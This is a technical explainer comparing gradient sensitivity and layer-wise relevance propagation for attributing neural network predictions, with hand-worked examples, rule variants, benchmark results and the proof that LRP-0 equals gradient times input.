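# Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient sensitivity compared

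## What does each method try to explain?

Gradient sensitivity and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Given a photograph that a trained network has classified as a scooter, for example, each method scores every pixel for how much it mattered to that classification. Both calculate the scores backward through the network, from the output to the input. The scores often disagree, in good part because a gradient score is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, while an LRP score is the share of the output assigned to that pixel.

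Such methods exist because nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by reading its parameters. VGG-16, a popular image classifier, has 138 million parameters and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one 224 by 224 pixel image, as Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

### The network and its two passes

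A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each made of simple computing units, with connections running only from one layer to the next. Every unit i outputs a number, its activation a_i. For an input unit the activation is just the input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. The connection from unit i to unit j has a weight w_ij, which training has fixed, and the product a_i w_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. Unit j adds up the contributions that reach it, together with a constant b_j called the bias. The sum is its pre-activation:

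z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j

A unit in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) then applies an activation function to z_j. In the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. A ReLU unit is active for a given input if its pre-activation is positive. The output unit has no ReLU, so its pre-activation is the output score f(x). A classifier has one such score per class, and each explanation concerns one score.

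The forward pass calculates the activations layer by layer, from the input up to f(x). A backward pass starts with a number at the output unit and passes it back through the same connections until every input has a score. Training uses a backward pass, called backpropagation, to calculate how each weight should change. Gradient sensitivity continues the same calculation down to the inputs without changing the weights. LRP uses its own rules to divide a quantity among the units below.

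When the inputs are pixels, the scores form a picture the same size as the image, which researchers usually display in colour as a heatmap. A heatmap can look plausible without explaining much. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the missing stroke on the left hints at why the classifier chose 3 over 8 or 9, while one that highlights the whole digit only shows where the ink is.

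### A network small enough to calculate by hand

Two inputs, three hidden units and no biases are enough to show every difference between the methods that matters here. The example network is:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- f = −h1 + 2·h2 + 4·h3

For the input x = (4, 1), the forward pass through the hidden layer gives these values:

| Hidden unit | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Pre-activation | Activation |
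|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| h3 | −4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The output is then f = −1·3 + 2·5 + 4·0 = 7. Units h1 and h2 are active and h3 is not. Units h1 and h3 receive opposite pre-activations, so they can never both be active, and whether x1 or x2 is larger determines which one is. Unit h3 has the largest outgoing weight in the network, 4, but it contributes nothing to the output at this input because h3 is inactive.

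### Two questions about one score

Someone might ask which small change to the input would alter the output of 7 most, or how much of the 7 comes from x1 and how much from x2.

Gradient sensitivity answers the question about change. Its basic quantity is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which f changes when x_i alone moves by a tiny amount. The score is usually the absolute value of the derivative or its square. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use the square and point out what the squares add up to:

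Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep f is at x. The scores therefore divide up this steepness rather than the value f(x). Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a network that detects cars, sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car.

LRP is meant to explain where the score f(x) comes from. It assigns each input a relevance R_i, and the relevances add up to the score, Σ_i R_i = f(x), at least approximately. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for classifiers whose output is positive when the learned structure is present and negative when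 it is absent. An output of zero is then the point of greatest uncertainty, and the relevances account for the difference between f(x) and zero.

Bach and colleagues argue that derivatives at x do not serve this purpose because f(x) and the slope of f at x have no direct relationship; a function can be high and flat. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), an earlier paper that promoted gradients, works through such a case. It describes three clusters of points side by side, with the middle cluster in a different class from its neighbours. Only the horizontal position decides the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its peak, so the derivative is zero in every direction and the gradient gives no explanation. Second derivatives show that the horizontal coordinate matters, but not in which direction.

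On real images, the answers to the two questions differ most visibly in empty regions. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares both kinds of heatmap for a photograph of a scooter. Parts of the empty street have high sensitivity, while the LRP map stays on scooter-like structures. The gradient map is right about the street, because pasting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the scooter score, and a derivative is meant to detect that kind of change. Baehrens and colleagues found the same behaviour useful for handwritten digits. For an image of a 2, the explanation vector marked the blank pixels where someone editing the image would have to add strokes to turn it into an 8.

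The question of how a score changes is better defined than the question of how to divide it among the inputs. Once the function and the point are fixed, the derivative (where it exists) has a definite value. Take f(x, y) = x·y at x = 2 and y = 3. The derivatives are 3 and 2, but the value 6 depends on both factors together, and arithmetic doesn't determine how much of it belongs to x. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and leave the choice of rule open. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the choice of a rule for each layer as a design decision that the user has to justify.

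### Weight against weight times value

A linear model strips away the complications of depth and leaves only the difference between the questions. Suppose a model scores film reviews by counting three words:

f = 5·(count of "masterpiece") + 2·(count of "good") − 3·(count of "slow")

A review contains "good" four times, "slow" once and "masterpiece" not at all. "Good" contributes 8 to the score, "slow" contributes −3 and "masterpiece" contributes 0, for a total of 5. The absolute derivatives are the sizes of the weights, which are 2 for "good", 3 for "slow" and 5 for "masterpiece". Ranking the words by sensitivity puts "masterpiece" first, "slow" second and "good" last, and ranking them by size of contribution reverses that order.

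Both rankings are correct. A publicist who can add one word to the review needs the sensitivities, which show that "masterpiece" would add 5 points and "good" only 2. A reader who wonders why the review scored 5 needs the contributions, which show the effect of the four uses of "good". If a second review contains only the word "masterpiece", the contributions become 5, 0 and 0, but the sensitivities stay the same because the weights do not depend on the text.

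This last fact is the main complaint in the chapter by Samek and colleagues. They want relevance scores to add up to the output, reflect how the model uses a feature in the particular case, and carry a sign that separates support from contradiction. In a linear model, weight times value meets all three conditions (apart from any bias, which belongs to no input), while the weight alone meets none. But these are conditions for answering the question about origin, so a method designed to answer the question about change fails them. The signed derivative, as Baehrens and colleagues define it, still has a clear sign, which indicates whether the prediction would rise or fall if the feature increased.

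Weight times value depends on what counts as zero, a weakness that the weight alone does not have. Suppose the average review contains "masterpiece" once, "good" four times and "slow" once, and the programmer feeds the model each count minus its average, adding a bias of 10 so that every review keeps its score. The first review now has the input values −1, 0 and 0. Its score is still 5, but the contributions are −5, 0 and 0, so the explanation has changed from "four uses of good" to "no masterpiece" even though the weights are the same. Image data raise the same issue, because zero may stand for black, white or the average image, depending on how the programmer prepared the pixels. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* accordingly classes LRP among the methods with an implicit baseline, a reference input that the user never states but that affects the result.

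*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that one map cannot, in general, answer both questions. The paper formalises a local notion of importance as weak dependence and a global one as completeness, and shows that no method that scores only the inputs can satisfy both. It avoids this limit by scoring the hidden units as well.

### Where the methods come from

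Sensitivity analysis of neural networks began as a tool for simplifying them. *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Zurada, 1994) includes a conference paper by Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete that uses output derivatives to decide which inputs a network can do without. They calculated the derivative of each output with respect to each input for every training example, then combined the results over the training set as a mean square, a mean absolute value or a maximum. In one test with four inputs and two outputs, both outputs had low sensitivity to the fourth input, and a new network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When the researchers removed an input that the analysis had marked as important, the network could no longer learn the task. Ecologists also adopted the technique. *Review and comparison of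 methods to study the contribution of variables*, by Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, includes partial derivatives among seven ways of measuring each input's contribution to a network's predictions.

The term "saliency map" is now common for gradient heatmaps, but Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) used it differently in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*. They trained networks on brain scans and defined the saliency of an input as the change in training error from removing it. Their maps located the visual cortex for an eye-movement task. Like the pruning work, this method describes what a network relies on across a whole data set, not for any single scan.

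Baehrens and colleagues used the derivative to explain individual predictions. In their largest experiment, a model used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether each of 6,512 chemical compounds causes mutations. Averaged over the test compounds, the gradients ranked nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations near the top. Only individual explanations could reveal that steroids were an exception to the usual effect of one substructure, epoxide. It raised the predicted risk for almost all other compounds that contained it, but its gradient was just below zero for steroids. This agrees with a 1983 report by chemists that steroids are immune to its effect.

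Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to large image classifiers. They too began from a linear model, and took it as evident that the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object. They tested this by using maps of the derivatives, plus a colour-based segmentation step, to draw boxes around objects. Their error rate in a 2013 localisation contest was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their system had no location labels to train on and the winner's did. The maps therefore do carry information about where the object is, even if some of the sensitivity falls on empty street.

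LRP followed in 2015, when Bach and colleagues applied it to neural networks and to an older family of image classifiers. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and co-workers with an earlier propagation scheme for hierarchical networks. Klaus-Robert Müller is an author of both the 2009 gradient paper and the LRP paper. Inventors of LRP also co-wrote all the 2015, 2016 and 2017 papers that contrast "more or less a car" with "a car", or the street with the scooter. This matters because these papers frame the problem of explanation in the form that LRP addresses.

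Later work tends to assign the two methods different purposes. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) calls the two families complementary, although it develops only the relevance family. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends LRP for checking which variables a trained model relies on, but considers it less suited to diagnosing how unstable the physical system is. Both methods are still used as baselines for new ones. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the raw gradient and several versions of LRP in its benchmark.

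### Five points of comparison

Because the two methods have different purposes, their backward passes differ. Five details of the backward pass determine whether they produce the same numbers for a given network and input.

| Point | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Signal | The quantity that each method places on the output unit and sends down |
| ReLUs | What happens to that quantity at a ReLU |
| Active units | What decides which units count as active |
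| Signs | The step, if any, at which a method discards minus signs |
| Total | Whether the scores in every layer add up to the same number |

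## What signal is sent backward?

The gradient pass sends derivatives backward, and the LRP pass sends portions of the output score. Both compute the value at unit i recursively from the values at the units j directly above it.

### Two recursions

Write g_i for the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of unit i. At the output unit this is the derivative of f with respect to itself, so the starting value is 1. A small increase in a_i changes the pre-activation of each unit j above it by w_ij times as much. If unit j is active, the change passes through its ReLU and affects the output at the rate g_j. Otherwise it disappears. Adding up the effects through all units j gives the chain rule:

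g_i = Σ_j w_ij · ReLU′(z_j) · g_j

The local derivative ReLU′(z_j) is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The output unit has no ReLU, so its local derivative is always 1.

LRP instead places f(x) on the output unit. It splits the relevance of every unit j into messages, one for each unit i that feeds into j, and the relevance of unit i is the sum of the messages that reach it:

R_i = Σ_j v_ij · R_j

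In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) make this a division by requiring the fractions v_ij to add up to 1 for each unit j. The fractions can still be negative or larger than 1, so a relevance of 3 may split into 4 and −1.

An LRP rule is a formula for v_ij. The simplest is LRP-0, which uses each unit's contribution as a fraction of the pre-activation:

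v_ij = a_i w_ij / z_j

If unit j has a bias b_j, the bias is part of z_j and absorbs a fraction b_j/z_j of the unit's relevance, which then reaches no input. Bach and colleagues mention that one can instead spread this fraction over the unit's inputs.

### Both passes by hand

At x = (4, 1) the example network has the output 7, with h1 and h2 active. The gradient pass starts with 1 at the output. Multiplying by the outgoing weights gives −1 for h1, 2 for h2 and 4 for h3. The local derivative of h3 is 0, so the 4 goes no further. The inputs then receive:

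- x1: 1·(−1) + 1·2 = 1
- x2: (−1)·(−1) + 1·2 = 3

The LRP-0 pass starts with 7. The contributions to the output are −3, 10 and 0, and they add up to 7, so these are also the relevances of h1, h2 and h3. Unit h1 has contributions of 4 from x1 and −1 from x2 and a pre-activation of 3, so its relevance of −3 splits into −4 and 1. The relevance of h2 splits in the proportion 4 to 1, into 8 and 2. The inputs receive:

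- x1: −4 + 8 = 4
- x2: 1 + 2 = 3

The message of 1 from h1 to x2 is positive even though both h1's relevance and x2's contribution to h1 are negative. Unit h1 lowers the output, and x2 makes h1 smaller, so LRP-0 counts x2 as support.

The gradient ranks x2 first, by 3 to 1, while LRP-0 ranks x1 first, by 4 to 3. The rankings differ because LRP-0 multiplies by activations and divides by pre-activations during the backward pass. The starting values don't affect either ranking, since both recursions are linear in the signal. Starting the gradient pass at 7 would give (7, 21), and starting the LRP pass at 1 would give (4/7, 3/7).

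### Why there are several rules

LRP-0 divides by z_j, which can be close to zero even when the contributions are large. If contributions of 100 and −99 leave a pre-activation of 1, then LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into messages of 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP-ε to limit such messages. It moves the denominator away from zero:

v_ij = a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))

With ε = 1, the messages in this case become 50 and −49.5, and half of the relevance is lost. The loss occurs mainly at units whose contributions are weak or nearly cancel. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the explanation sparser.

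The αβ-rule prevents cancellation in a different way, by dividing the relevance separately over the positive and the negative contributions:

v_ij = α · (a_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (a_k w_kj)⁺ − β · (a_i w_ij)⁻ / Σ_k (a_k w_kj)⁻

Here (·)⁺ keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero, (·)⁻ does the same for negative values, and α − β = 1. All terms in each sum have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and the rule needs no ε that absorbs relevance. The weights α and β also let the user set how much negative contributions count. Montavon and colleagues report that a non-zero β makes image heatmaps sparser. They found that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

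The sign convention for β varies between papers. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, and the 2015 evaluation by Samek and colleagues uses the same convention. The evaluation's setting "α = 2, β = −1" is therefore α = 2, β = 1 in this report. Binder and colleagues replace α with 1 + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions drop out and the αβ-rule becomes the z⁺-rule:

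v_ij = (a_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (a_k w_kj)⁺

If the output score is positive, the rule makes all relevances positive or zero. It has no parameter to choose, and it is also the core of a method called excitation backprop.

The γ-rule lies between LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule. It enlarges the positive weights before splitting, which favours positive contributions without removing the negative ones:

v_ij = a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺)

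For unit h1, whose contributions are 4 and −1, LRP-0 gives the fractions 1.33 and −0.33. LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives 1.14 and −0.14. As γ grows, the fractions approach 1 and 0, which are the values the z⁺-rule gives.

Applying each rule to both layers of the example network gives these results:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| LRP-0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3.21 | 2.11 | 5.32 |
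| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 5.18 | 1.82 | 7 |
| z⁺-rule | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | −2.8 | 9.8 | 7 |

The z⁺-rule gives all 7 points to h2, the only hidden unit with a positive contribution to the output, and then splits them 4 to 1. The αβ-rule with α = 2 gives 14 to h2 and −7 to h1. Unit h2 has no negative contributions for the β part to use, so the calculation splits its 14 by the z⁺-rule. The −7 becomes −14 for x1 and 7 for x2, which puts x2 far ahead. LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule both disagree with the gradient about which input comes first, but different LRP rules give different answers even in a network with five units below the output.

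### Units of measurement and the place of activations

A derivative is an amount of output per unit of input. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, interpret the derivative as the rise in the output when an input increases by one, assuming the model behaves linearly. In the example network, raising x2 from 1 to 2 raises the output by 3, from 7 to 10, which matches the derivative. Raising x2 from 1 to 5 raises the output by 15 instead of the expected 12, because h3 becomes active as x2 increases.

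Relevance is an amount of output, whereas a derivative is a change in output per unit of input. If x1 is a length of 4 metres, and it is recorded as 400 centimetres with its weights divided by 100, the network still calculates the same function of that length. The derivative for x1 falls from 1 to 0.01, but its contributions do not change, and LRP-0 still assigns it 4. A sensitivity ranking of inputs such as age, income and blood pressure therefore depends on their units. Image heatmaps mostly avoid this problem because pixels all share one unit.

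The forward activations also enter the two passes at different places. Montavon and colleagues break one LRP step into four operations. For LRP-0 without biases they are:

1. Calculate the pre-activations, z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij.
2. Divide the relevance by them, s_j = R_j / z_j.
3. Send the result back through the weights, c_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j.
4. Multiply by the activations, R_i = a_i c_i.

The third operation is the same one backpropagation performs at a layer of weights, and Montavon and colleagues use a standard software library's gradient function for it. The activations enter before this operation, through the division, and again after it. Between the hidden layer and the inputs of the example network, the second operation gives s = (−1, 2, 0), the third gives c = (1, 3) and the last gives R = (4, 3). Here c equals the gradient, as expected for LRP-0 in a ReLU network. For the z⁺-rule, which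 uses only positive weights, c is (1.4, 1.4). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes the LRP equation as a smooth variant of the chain rule.

Activations affect the gradient only by determining which ReLUs are active. Moving the input from (4, 1) to (4, 3) leaves the same two units active, so the gradient is still (1, 3). The output rises to 13, and LRP-0 now gives (4, 9), assigning more relevance to x2 than to x1.

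### Starting from a score or from a probability

Most classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns the class scores, also known as logits, into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

A backward pass can start before or after this layer. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out what the softmax does to a gradient. Their result can take this form:

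∂p_c/∂x = p_c · Σ_k p_k · (∂f_c/∂x − ∂f_k/∂x)

The gradient of a class's probability compares that class with all the others. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. Starting Grad-CAM from the probability subtracts the heatmaps of the other classes, so regions that support those classes drop out of the result.

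Suppose the example network has a second class whose score is h2, which is 5 at x = (4, 1) and has the gradient (1, 1). The first class then has a probability of 0.88, and the product of the two probabilities is about 0.105. The gradient of the first probability is 0.105 × [(1, 3) − (1, 1)] = (0, 0.21). The derivative for x1 is zero because raising x1 slightly adds the same amount to both scores. A backward pass from the first class's logit still gives x1 a derivative of 1 and, under LRP-0, 4 of the 7 units of relevance.

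The gradient of the probability nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. In a two-class network that is 99.9% certain, it is scaled by the product of the two probabilities, which is about 0.001. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest using logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path of inputs. They also tried the logarithm of the probability. For Grad-CAM this made hardly any visible difference, as expected, because the two gradients at a single input differ only by the factor p_c.

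Logits have a different weakness, which is that their explanations can change when the network's predictions don't. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. For example, adding 5·h1 + 5·h2 − 5·h3 to both scores of the example network, which equals 10·x1 for any positive inputs, doesn't change its predictions. But the gradient of the first score changes from (1, 3) to (11, 3), and the LRP-0 relevances change from (4, 3) to (44, 3).

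*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such a change to an image classifier, using units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The change badly distorts the Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from logits and leaves those computed from probabilities unchanged. The paper argues that much the same holds for LRP, and the figures above confirm this for LRP-0. Lerma and Lucas add that ordinary training could produce two networks that differ in this way, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. Neither paper establishes how often this happens without deliberate tampering.

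LRP users normally start from the logit. The chapter by Samek and colleagues does so, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax layer before the backward pass. Replacing the logit f_c with the probability p_c at the output unit would only multiply every relevance by the same number, whereas passing the signal through the softmax introduces the comparison with rival classes. If a prediction is wrong, Samek and colleagues suggest starting from the correct class instead, to see what evidence the network found for it.

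### A special rule for pixels

The z⁺-rule and the γ-rule suit hidden layers because the activations there are never negative, but pixel values can be negative if zero stands for the average image. If zero stands for black instead, a black pixel contributes nothing, so all the rules above give it no relevance, even when a unit responds to an edge because one side of the edge is dark.

The z^B-rule (B for "box") takes account of the range of possible values. If pixel i must lie between l_i and h_i, with l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i, the fractions are:

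v_ij = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻)

The z^B-rule credits a pixel with a positive weight for its distance above the lowest possible value, and a pixel with a negative weight for its distance below the highest, so neither amount can be negative. If the inputs of the example network are pixels between 0 and 5, x1, which has a positive weight into h1, lies 4 above the minimum, and x2, which has a negative weight, lies 4 below the maximum. Each therefore receives half of h1's relevance. Using the z^B-rule at the inputs and LRP-0 above them gives x1 a relevance of 6.5 and x2 a relevance of 0.5.

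The formula comes from a theory of LRP called deep Taylor decomposition. The theory treats the relevance of unit j as its activation times a constant c_j and expands it around a reference point ã, a hypothetical set of activations in the layer below. The message to unit i is then (a_i − ã_i)·w_ij·c_j. According to the chapter by Samek and colleagues, LRP-0 has its reference point at zero, far from the actual activations. LRP-ε moves the reference point to ε/(a_j + ε) times the actual activations. For h1 with ε = 1, that is a quarter of them, or (1, 0.25). The z^B-rule keeps the reference point within the range of real pixel values.

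For inputs that can take any real value, the theory yields the w²-rule, which splits relevance in proportion to squared weights, regardless of the input values. The flat rule gives every input of a unit an equal share. It shows which region feeds into a unit, but not which pixels within that region made the unit respond.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule for the whole network. LRP-0 works badly this way in deep networks because it closely follows the gradient, which in deep ReLU networks can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. This effect, called gradient shattering, fills the heatmap with noise. The αβ-rule is much less noisy, but when applied throughout the network it tends to highlight the same strongly activated features whichever class the user asks about.

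The usual compromise applies LRP-0 or LRP-ε to the fully connected layers near the output, where the network separates the classes. The convolutional layers below, where most of the noise would arise, get a rule that favours positive contributions, and the input layer gets its own rule. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for example, uses LRP-ε near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and the z^B-rule near the input.

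Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, measured whether mixing LRP rules across layers helps. They used two image collections in which people had drawn boxes around the objects, and calculated the fraction of positive relevance inside the box. They multiplied this fraction by the ratio of image area to box area, so that an evenly coloured heatmap scores 1 and small objects count for more. Their best mixture used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the αβ-rule with α = 2 in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the input.

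| Rules | CaffeNet on PASCAL VOC | VGG-16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| z⁺-rule throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Best mixture | 2.72 | 1.90 |

The mixture performs best on both networks. LRP-0 does better than the z⁺-rule on CaffeNet but worse on VGG-16, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on VGG-16 to that network's greater depth. Without the adjustment for object size, the differences on ImageNet are modest. The mixture places 71% of the positive relevance inside the box, the z⁺-rule 70% and LRP-0 63%, while an even heatmap would place 55% there.

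This test gives higher scores to heatmaps that stay on the object, which is right only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this assumption by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, so the assumption holds on average, though not necessarily for every image.

A different test can favour different rules. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with random colours and recorded how quickly the class score fell. When they applied a single rule throughout the network, LRP-ε with ε = 1 did best and the z⁺-rule did worst, both on ImageNet and on MIT Places, a collection of scenes. They did not test mixtures of rules.

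The best choice of rule also varies with the task. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compared uniform and mixed rules on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. According to the chapter by Samek and colleagues, using the z⁺-rule in all layers of that network worked better than a mixture with LRP-ε. They also report that LRP-ε works well for a convolutional network that classifies text. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they recommend starting with the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer. If an objective measure of quality is available, they suggest trying combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores highest. The plain gradient has no rules to tune, so selecting LRP's rules on a benchmark's own test data gives LRP an advantage.

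## When is relevance the same as gradient times input?

At x = (4, 1), the example network has the gradient (1, 3). Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 4·1 = 4 and 1·3 = 3, the same relevances that LRP-0 assigns. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that the two methods agree in ReLU networks of any depth, under a few conditions. Their paper introduced DeepLIFT, a rival method that compares activations with those for a reference input. The proof placed LRP among the gradient methods they hoped to improve on.

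Unlike gradient sensitivity, gradient times input keeps the sign of the derivative and gives an input of zero a score of zero, even if the output is very sensitive to that input.

### How the denominators cancel

A path is a chain of connections from one input to the output, with one unit in each layer. LRP-0 sends relevance down a path by multiplying the output score by one fraction per connection. For a path from input i through hidden unit j, with w_j as the weight from j to the output, the result is:

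(a_i w_ij / z_j) · (a_j w_j / f(x)) · f(x)

If unit j is active, its ReLU leaves the pre-activation unchanged, so a_j = z_j and the two cancel. The output score in the denominator cancels with the starting value, leaving a_i w_ij w_j, which is the input times the weights along the path. If unit j is inactive, a_j is zero and the path carries no relevance. By the chain rule, the derivative along a path is likewise the product of its weights if the path is active and zero otherwise.

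The example network has four active paths at x = (4, 1):

| Path | LRP-0 | Input times weights |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → output | 4/3 · (−3/7) · 7 = −4 | 4 · 1 · (−1) = −4 |
| x1 → h2 → output | 4/5 · 10/7 · 7 = 8 | 4 · 1 · 2 = 8 |
| x2 → h1 → output | (−1/3) · (−3/7) · 7 = 1 | 1 · (−1) · (−1) = 1 |
| x2 → h2 → output | 1/5 · 10/7 · 7 = 2 | 1 · 1 · 2 = 2 |

Each further layer adds one denominator and one activation that cancels it. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation*, turn this into a proof by induction that R_i = a_i g_i for every unit in the network, not just for the inputs. The equation holds at the output, where the relevance is f(x) and the derivative is 1. If it holds for all units j in one layer, then a unit i in the layer below receives:

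R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j g_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · g_j

The ratio a_j / z_j is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so it equals ReLU′(z_j). The sum is then the chain rule for g_i, which gives R_i = a_i g_i. The proof also covers max-pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each group, because both methods send the whole signal to the unit with that activation.

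Small pre-activations cause less trouble for LRP-0 than its formula, which divides by them, suggests. If contributions of 100 and −99.99 leave a unit with a pre-activation of 0.01, the unit's relevance is only 0.01·g_j, so the messages are 100·g_j and −99.99·g_j. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input gives the same result without division, which removes the numerical problem. The large opposing messages remain because they are part of gradient times input too.

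### What LRP-0 inherits from the gradient

While the same units stay active, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, and LRP-0 divides the value of that function among the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues warn that the scores therefore share a weakness of linear weights already known in brain imaging. Suppose one sensor, x1, records a signal plus noise, and a second, x2, records only the same noise. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal. With a signal of 5 and noise of 3, gradient times input is (8, −3). These scores correctly describe how the model uses the sensors, but x2 receives a nonzero score even though it contains no signal.

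Kindermans and colleagues also added increasing noise to images of handwritten digits and explained the predictions of a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Without noise, the LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp, partly because the blank pixels had the value zero. These heatmaps got worse as the noise grew, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. They compared the maps by eye and on one small network, but the result agrees with the proof, since multiplying the gradient by a noisy input puts the noise into the heatmap.

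### The conditions

Apart from using LRP-0 in every layer, the proof by Shrikumar and colleagues needs four conditions:

1. All activation functions are piecewise linear.
2. Each denominator includes the unit's bias.
3. The stabiliser ε is zero or negligible.
4. The backward pass starts with the output unit's own score, before any sigmoid or softmax.

The first condition is slightly too broad, because the pieces of the activation function must also lie on straight lines through the origin. The ReLU meets this requirement, as does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. A ReLU with a ceiling of 6 does not meet it. That function is piecewise linear, but at a pre-activation of 8 its derivative is 0, while a_j / z_j is 6/8.

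The fourth condition affects only the scale of the scores, since LRP is linear in its starting value.

A larger ε changes the scores unevenly, because it scales the gradient signal passed back through each active unit by z_j / (z_j + ε). With ε = 1 in the example network, this factor is 7/8 at the output, 3/4 at h1 and 5/6 at h2, so input x1 receives a score of 4 · 7/8 · (−3/4 + 2 · 5/6) ≈ 3.21 instead of 4.

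*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses ε = 0.1 in a ReLU network, which it describes as relatively large. The resulting relevances resemble gradient times input but are smoother, because units with small pre-activations count for less. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) divides LRP-ε relevances by the activations to obtain a rule that closely resembles backpropagation. It does this to explain why optimising LRP-ε heatmaps during training had worked better than optimising LRP-0 heatmaps, which are noisy in deep networks.

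### Other activation functions

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result beyond the ReLU. For any activation function σ, they show that LRP-ε with a negligible ε equals the input times a modified gradient ĝ:

ĝ_i = Σ_j w_ij · (σ(z_j) / z_j) · ĝ_j

This is the chain rule with σ(z_j)/z_j in place of the derivative σ′(z_j). The derivative is the slope of the curve at z_j, whereas the ratio is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. For a ReLU the two slopes are equal. For other functions they can be far apart:

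| Activation function | Pre-activation | Derivative | Ratio used by LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| SiLU | −2 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.25 |

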